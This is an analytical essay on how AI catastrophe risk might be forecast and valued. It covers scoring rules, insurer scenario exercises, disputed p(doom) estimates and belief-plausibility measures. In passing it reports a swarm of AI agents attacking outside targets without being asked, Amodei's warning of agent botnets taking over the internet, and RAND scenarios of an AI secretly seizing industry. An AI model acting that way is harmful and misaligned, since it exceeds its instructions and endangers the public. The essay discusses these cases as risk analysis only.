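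A good record on ordinary questions is also a poor guide to skill with rare events, because of how forecasting contests are scored. A common method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Under this method, a forecaster who says 40% for events that happen 30% of the time scores an average of 0.01 points per question worse than someone who says 30%. A forecaster who says 1% for events that happen once in a thousand times scores only 0.00008 points worse than someone who gives the true frequency. Her estimate is ten times too high, but her penalty is less than a hundredth of the first forecaster's. She could overestimate or underestimate every rare danger tenfold and still win the contest.

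### Asking insurers to price a disaster

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the United States already has a suitable exercise to copy in its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Certain insurers have to offer cover against terrorism, and the federal government pays most of the losses above a threshold. In a yearly "data call", the Treasury collects data from insurers, including estimates of what they would lose in a hypothetical attack.

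In an August essay, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe this year's scenario, in which terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates, and insurers estimate their losses and how much the government would pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion.

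Carpenter and colleagues want the government to set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. They argue that the scenarios would suggest countermeasures even if the figures were rough, and that repeating the exercise every year would build expertise. It would also be cheap, since the federal terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

The existing data call is mainly for losses, which can't be weighed against the cost of a rule without probabilities. An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), proposes that an agency write a detailed story of a catastrophe and pass it to a separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with figures for real events, publishes the result and writes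 the next story. In its simplest form, the combined figure is the expected yearly loss, added up over all types of event.

The full model treats catastrophes as sudden jumps that occur at random, so it also gives the spread of losses around this average. An invented example with three scenarios shows how the numbers combine.

| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
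| Week-long cloud outage | 1 in 50 | $20 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Regional blackout | 1 in 200 | $250 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Engineered epidemic | 1 in 1,000 | $5 trillion | $5 billion |
| Any of the three | 1 in 38 | | $6.65 billion |

The epidemic makes up three quarters of the total. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, the total falls to $2.15 billion, and if it is 1 in 100, the total rises to $51.65 billion. The total therefore depends most on the epidemic's rate, which is the number underwriters have the least evidence for.

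The scenarios' precise details make that number harder to estimate. They help an insurer work out a loss, because it can look up which of its customers are near the crash. But a plane crash at given coordinates on a given day has almost no chance of happening. To estimate a rate, the underwriters have to decide which similar attacks the scenario stands for, and two underwriters could choose very different sets.

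Carpenter and colleagues derive mathematically that an analyst who ignores imagined catastrophes will underestimate the risk. But they measure the underestimate against their own procedure's estimate, and they assume that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. They acknowledge that without a real catastrophe "there is no reality check". The calculation also requires event types that don't overlap. Every new story adds to the total, so an agency that wrote two versions of the same attack could count it twice.

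They expect the underwriters to restrain an alarmist agency by assigning very low rates to its most extreme scenarios. Keeping the two jobs separate should help. But they also find that if the underwriters were alarmist too, a single exaggerated scenario could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a system. The model can't show whether real underwriters would calm a panic or join it.

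### How good are insurers' figures?

In the programme's first two decades, no attack triggered a federal payment, so insurers' estimates for large terrorist attacks have never been tested against a comparable real loss. Carpenter and colleagues point instead to the growth of a healthy market in terrorism insurance, which many people in 2001 had thought impossible. That growth is evidence that insurers will sell cover when the government takes most of the extreme losses, but not that their estimates of those losses are accurate.

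They also argue that the exercise is more reliable because nearly all insurers take part, more than 700 in 2017 by one estimate, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. But in the Treasury's data call, each insurer reports on its own policies, so having more answers makes the total more complete. The answers are not independent estimates of the same quantity, with errors that might cancel out. If many insurers use the same commercial model to estimate damage, a mistake in that model will affect the total.

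Cyber insurance has had more real claims to learn from, and the results are mixed. In comments to the Treasury in May, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, says the market still has gaps in cover and volatile prices after two decades. Premiums in that market, at just over $14 billion, are less than 3% of GovAI's estimate of yearly cybercrime damage, so insurers see only a small part of the losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that cyber insurers never developed a way to verify how well their customers protect themselves.

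A deeper problem is that one flaw in widely used software can produce claims from thousands of customers at once, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies points out. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and can soon tell from its records whether 1% was right. If all the losses come from one shared flaw, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second, decades of records could make the risk look like zero.

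AI catastrophes would mostly be of the second kind, and insurers have even less evidence to work with. The largest AI companies already struggle to buy as much insurance as they want, according to EconoFact. CSIS says that all pricing requires data on how often losses occur and how large they are, and that AI lacks this data. It proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation safety. Such a database would help insurers estimate frequent, moderate losses. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from those losses, an analyst would still have to assume how quickly the probability falls as the damage grows.

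Insurers also have less reason to get the largest figures right. An underwriter who misjudges the risk of house fires costs the company money within a few years. But in the terrorism programme the government pays most of the loss above the threshold, and an insurer loses no more in a catastrophe that bankrupts the whole industry than in one that only just bankrupts the insurer itself. Insurers would not pay for many of the harms in the AI debate. Most people who die in an epidemic have no policy that pays anything close to the $10 million at which governments value a life.

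An agency could easily test at least the loss figures by including a disguised version of a real but little-known incident among its scenarios and comparing the underwriters' estimates with what the incident cost, much as Murray and colleagues tested their reviewer with false baselines. If underwriters were far off on a $1 billion incident, their estimates for a $1 trillion one would deserve little trust. Accurate answers would show that they can estimate the damage once an attack has happened, but their estimates of how likely an attack is would remain untested.

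## Should a probability that cannot be verified count in policy?

No laboratory trial or insurance exercise can check the claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, made this claim in September 2026 in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the company. Coxon had written that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

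Hubinger described the 10% as his personal view and said the risk from existing models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He worried about future systems far more capable than people and said researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning them. News reports of his post mention no calculation behind the number.

### What Congress did with the figure

Within days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Senator Ted Cruz recalled that Elon Musk had once put the odds of AI destroying humanity at 10–20% (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*). Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, while Senator Ruben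 Gallego proposed a select committee. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried more about losing the AI race (The Indian Express, *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*).

Politicians used the same warnings to argue for a kill switch, a ban and a committee, which differ enormously in cost. To choose between them, Congress would have needed estimates of how much each would lower the risk, and none of these reports mentions any. Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported. The 10% seems to have added urgency to existing proposals without helping anyone compare them. But one senior House Democrat told Solender that people who bring extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

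### A botnet within 6 to 12 months

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive raised a more specific worry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control, and he put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. His evidence was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. That swarm did little economic damage, but he thought a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have been catastrophic.

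Amodei gave a rough date and a rough size for the damage, but no probability. His claim is also about what a swarm could do. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, he may still have been right about the capability, because companies may have kept their agents under control. His plan doesn't depend on a number. It would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, then have companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and finally seek cooperation with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the first principle for legislation in Amodei's follow-up essay is a requirement for risk assessments.

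Security specialists interviewed in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the botnet. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, whereas a swarm needs AI models and computing power. Greg Notch of Expel complained that anyone can invent such plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, however, said swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage by compromising a few widely used software providers.

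Much of this disagreement is about how to define the event. Madduluri's attack could reach the lower end of Amodei's damage figure without anyone controlling the entire internet. Lee's objection is more useful because it is about a step that would have to succeed. The agents might steal computing power instead of paying for it, but most of the cheap devices in an ordinary botnet couldn't run a powerful model.

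Hubinger's figure is harder to examine this way because he didn't list any steps. Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the public treats a percentage from a senior alignment researcher as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

### Three ways to justify a probability

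*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) made a fuller version of this case two years earlier. The two Princeton computer scientists reissued the essay in autumn 2026 because they thought talk of p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad, was influencing policy more than ever. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP forecasting panel discussed earlier. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none works for extinction from AI.

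One way to estimate a probability is to look at similar past events, known as a reference class. A car insurer uses the records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

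Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus answered their essay soon after it appeared. She points out that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but governments still have to judge how likely it is. She also cites Metaculus's forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators still denied it would happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This shows that forecasters can combine scattered evidence about an unusual event. But countries have invaded their neighbours many times, and new evidence about Russian troops arrived every week, so we can learn little from this example about forecasts of extinction.

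The second way is to calculate the risk from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate the size of impact that would darken the sky and destroy the world's agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would keep control of such an AI.

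Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* calls for better evidence from people who warn of AI catastrophe and recommends following a precedent from 1942. Scientists on what became the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions could produce it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

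The precedent supports the other side at least as well. In 1942 the people who wanted to build the bomb checked that it would not ignite the atmosphere, rather than requiring others to prove that it would. By that standard, AI companies would have to show, before building a superintelligent system, that it would not kill everyone. They have no theory that would let them show this, for the same reason that Hubinger has none to support his 10% estimate.

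The third way is to rely on the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 tournament described earlier, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. A good record can be a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show skill at forecasting extinction.

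### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Their argument about records uses two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who predict events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so a one-in-a-million event gets 1%. The logarithmic score gives each of them

score = ln(probability given to what actually happened)

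which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for anything else. On an event with a true probability of 0.1%, G scores about 0.007 points worse than F on average. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so G's average over all events is just 0.000025 points worse. Chance makes the scores vary far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take around a trillion.

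These figures are orders of magnitude. A hand calculation that keeps the constants they drop gives about 2 billion for the logarithmic score. Both figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so one may get easier questions or better luck. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and most of the noise disappears. By the same hand calculation, about 110,000 shared forecasts would then be enough, or about 1,100 if the organisers asked only about events with true probabilities below 1%.

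A very large error is even easier to detect. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing no events would be only about 5%, so G is probably overestimating. Such an error would not show up in a contest that mixes all kinds of questions, but it would in one with enough rare events, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call it undetectable in general.

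That still doesn't help anyone judge Hubinger. Forecasters could practise on hundreds of rare events, such as dam failures or coups in stable countries, and a good record would show that they can tell 1% from 0.01% in those cases. Whether the skill carries over to superintelligence is the reference-class problem again. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the problem to an excellent election forecaster announcing that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the announcement.

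### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the published probabilities to be too high. Many people become AI researchers because they think the technology will change the world, and people who believe that can easily believe it will end badly. They say that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment to the cause among AI safety researchers. Many forecasters also belong to communities that worry about extinction. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but these groups get no such correction.

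Selection can also bias estimates downward. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build may refuse to work at the companies developing it, and those who stay have a financial reason to think the danger is manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor mention possible causes of underestimation only in a footnote. They find these causes less persuasive and leave them aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom should have to prove their case. This is a defensible view of the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence about which way the estimates are wrong. An analyst who corrected only the errors that raise an estimate would end up with an estimate that is too low.

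Another of their reasons is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens. From this they conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range. Strictly, the score rewards her for reporting the mean of the range. They acknowledge this in another footnote, and suggest there that the median may be closer to what people call a true belief. But the mean is the right number for making a decision, as critics of Bates's simulation of Carlsmith's argument pointed out.

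### Are words any better?

Even a carefully made probability can lose its meaning when policymakers interpret it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer that experts state their concern in words.

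Hickman replies that words are worse than numbers. She argues that people interpret the same phrase very differently, and cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers said what various expressions of likelihood meant to them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", which could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a billion to another. Khan's remark supports Hickman, since listeners could see that Khan's idea of optimism was unusual only because she gave a number.

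Hickman also values numbers because people can use them to state how they would change their minds. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both would worry more if AI helped someone shut down the US power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it did. The second thinks it has an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%.

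The first person's numbers contradict one another. A 1% chance of an attack, with a risk of one in a thousand after it, makes the overall risk at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the initial estimate of one in a million. Hickman doesn't mention this, but it strengthens her case, since nobody could have found the mistake if the first person had called the risk "tiny" and the attack "unlikely". Consistency is still a weak test, because the second person's numbers are consistent and could all be badly wrong.

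### Whom must the government convince?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government restricts AI because of a forecast, it has to be able to explain the forecast to the public. They think this matters most when a rule is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a restriction on releasing models that anyone can download, which would require companies and users to give up real benefits because of a speculative danger.

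This principle explains why a bare percentage from an expert isn't enough, but it doesn't settle what the government should do instead. If Hubinger is right, a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk of death, and reasonable people can reject the belief that this is acceptable. Their objection deserves an answer as much as that of a developer who can't release a model. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the absence of restrictions as a default that needs no defence. That is normal for most products, but governments already require the makers of new medicines and nuclear power stations to show that they are safe.

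A reader's comment under the essay made a related objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase extinction risk. They can know that a measure would increase a risk without knowing the size of the risk, just as a doctor can know that a drug is harmful without knowing how ill the patient is. But they need evidence that restrictions would have this effect, and their claim is also a prediction about an unprecedented event, without a reference class or a tested theory. They left the argument for it to a later essay.

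Another commenter pointed out that AI risk has no baseline that excludes efforts to prevent harm, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. Analysts can define the risk from asteroids as the risk if nobody tries to deflect one, but AI companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a useful product. A single p(doom) therefore mixes the danger with everything people might do about it. The commenter concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. That goes too far, since forecasters can give separate estimates with and without a rule, as in the biorisk survey described earlier.

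### Policies for every level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. They think governments could use forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs or military spending, because forecasters can build a track record on those, but that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers' opinions.

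Suppose that better security for hospital computers would cost $1 billion a year and prevent $2 billion in losses from ordinary cybercrime. It would pass a cost-benefit test without counting any reduction in extinction risk, so people who disagree widely about that risk can support it. Governments can adopt such measures without waiting for the experts to agree.

The difficulty comes with measures that pay off only if the risk is substantial. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion a year more than its ordinary benefits, and would reduce the yearly risk of extinction by a tenth. A government that counts only 340 million American lives, at $10 million each, would value the loss at $3.4 quadrillion. The rule breaks even if

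yearly risk = $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $3.4 quadrillion)

or about 1 in 34,000. A government that accepts the other numbers but rejects the rule because of its cost is therefore acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not anyone states a probability. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, more than 300 times higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's test would reject the rule in every case, because it does more harm than good if the risk is negligible.

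They can resist this conclusion by denying that the rule would reduce the risk by a tenth, which makes the dispute about the rule's effectiveness. They can also argue that governments shouldn't impose costs on the basis of unsupported probabilities, even when the expected benefits are larger. Many people accept limits of this kind in criminal law, where a court can't convict a defendant just because a conviction would probably do some good. But acquitting a guilty person doesn't put the whole population at risk, so the comparison becomes less convincing as the possible harm grows.

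Hickman asks which range of estimates Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and the first commenter asks why policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. Both questions concern which estimates a policy must account for. If the range stops at one in a million, almost no costly measure will pass, and if it includes 10%, strict rules can look justified. Choosing the range requires the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep out of policy. Their advice works well for choosing the first measures, but not for deciding whether to go further.

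Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* gives another argument for acting without forecasts. It distinguishes anticipation (considering what could happen) from prediction, and notes that people insure their houses without knowing whether a flood will come. But homeowners need some idea of the odds to tell a fair premium from an absurd one.

### Belief and plausibility

If a single probability isn't informative enough, experts could report more than one number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

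Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and you want to know how likely a star is on the next roll.

- You know of one star among six faces, so your belief in a star is 1/6.
- One of the three faces you have seen has a star. If the hidden faces are similar, the probability is 1/3.
- Only two faces definitely have no star, so up to four could have one, and the plausibility is 4/6.

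The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes entirely from the hidden faces. If you could see every face, the three answers would be the same.

For an expert's view of AI, Lohn divides 100% into evidence for a catastrophe (*C*), evidence against it (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

The last formula leaves ignorance out, so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability.

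| Invented case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with complete evidence | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Sceptical expert | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned expert | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

The first two experts would both answer "25%" if a senator asked for their p(doom). The first knows everything relevant and considers the future random, like the roll of a die whose faces are all known. The second knows almost nothing, and the little evidence she has is three to one against a catastrophe. The difference matters to the senator because more research can't improve the first expert's estimate but could completely change the second's. In the second case, a delay to learn more may be worthwhile if it would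 do little harm.

The last two rows use the probabilities that the sceptical and concerned groups gave at the start of the 2023 debate described earlier. Their answers were 250 times apart, yet Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in a catastrophe and disagreed only about how much evidence there is that AI will be safe. He doubts that they did, because the concerned group found the arguments for a catastrophe more convincing. But nobody asked the participants the questions that would have settled it.

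He therefore recommends that policymakers also ask every expert how strong the evidence is for and against the risk occurring, neither of which can be inferred from Hubinger's 10% estimate.

### Where the method falls short

Experts would still have to invent the numbers for belief and plausibility. Lohn accepts that these are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. Choosing this formula for probability means assuming that what the expert doesn't know resembles the little she does know, so in the second row of the table, the probability depends entirely on 0.4% of the possible evidence. Another common convention, dividing ignorance equally between the two outcomes, would give her a probability of almost 50%.

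The results also depend on how analysts combine the judgments of several experts. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about everything else, their evidence accumulates, and the combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%.

Suppose instead that the remaining 85% and 80% are evidence against a catastrophe. The two experts' agreement that there will be a catastrophe then has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3%, and their agreement that there won't be one has a weight of 68%. The other 29% is conflict. One rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 3% and raises the plausibility to 32%. Another discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. The same two answers can therefore produce a belief of 3%, 4.2% or 32%, depending on how the analyst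 treats the remainder and the conflict. If the experts have read the same articles, they aren't independent, and the analyst needs another rule.

People who agreed on the numbers could still disagree about which one should guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite a belief of 0.1% as proof that there is too little evidence to restrict anyone's freedom, while a supporter of strict rules could cite a plausibility of 99.7% as proof that nobody has shown AI to be safe. Lohn expects that such high plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policies. A politician who quoted only the plausibility would mislead people more than one who quoted a p(doom) of 25%, because "99.7% plausible" sounds nearly certain but can mean that almost nothing is known.

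### Pathways instead of totals

A critique in Breakthrough Journal would give overall probabilities much less attention. Its two authors say they have no special expertise in AI, but they have spent years arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe. That work taught them to examine the ways a disaster could happen and the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise-looking figure. They expect most new dangers to resemble old ones and to need familiar remedies.

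They also think the debate concentrates too much on extinction. They discuss a 2025 RAND study that looked for ways AI could kill every human. RAND ruled out nuclear war as a means of extinction because the world has too few usable warheads, although a war could still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. It considered extinction plausible if AI secretly produced huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. A reader given only a single probability would never see the assumption that it couldn't. A threshold of extinction can also distort priorities, because an estimate of extinction alone would exclude a war that killed 3 billion people.

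The critique is less convincing about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. According to the critique, there is no clear evidence of such dangerous behaviour in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and the alarming incidents all came from tests designed to push models to their limits. That is a fair reply to claims that today's products are about to cause a catastrophe, but Hubinger also considers the risk from today's models low, and his 10% estimate is about systems that don't exist yet.

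Studying pathways still requires judgment, because someone has to estimate how likely each one is. Righetti's bioterrorism model, for example, follows a pathway step by step but relies on a guess about how many people would want to start an epidemic. A list of pathways also leaves out any that nobody has thought of, which is a serious gap when the danger comes from a system smarter than the people making the list. Studying pathways works better for Amodei's botnet, which would have to break into many different networks, find enough computing power and survive attempts to remove it. Researchers could test AI agents on each of these tasks in a closed network without first agreeing on the probability that a botnet will take over the internet.
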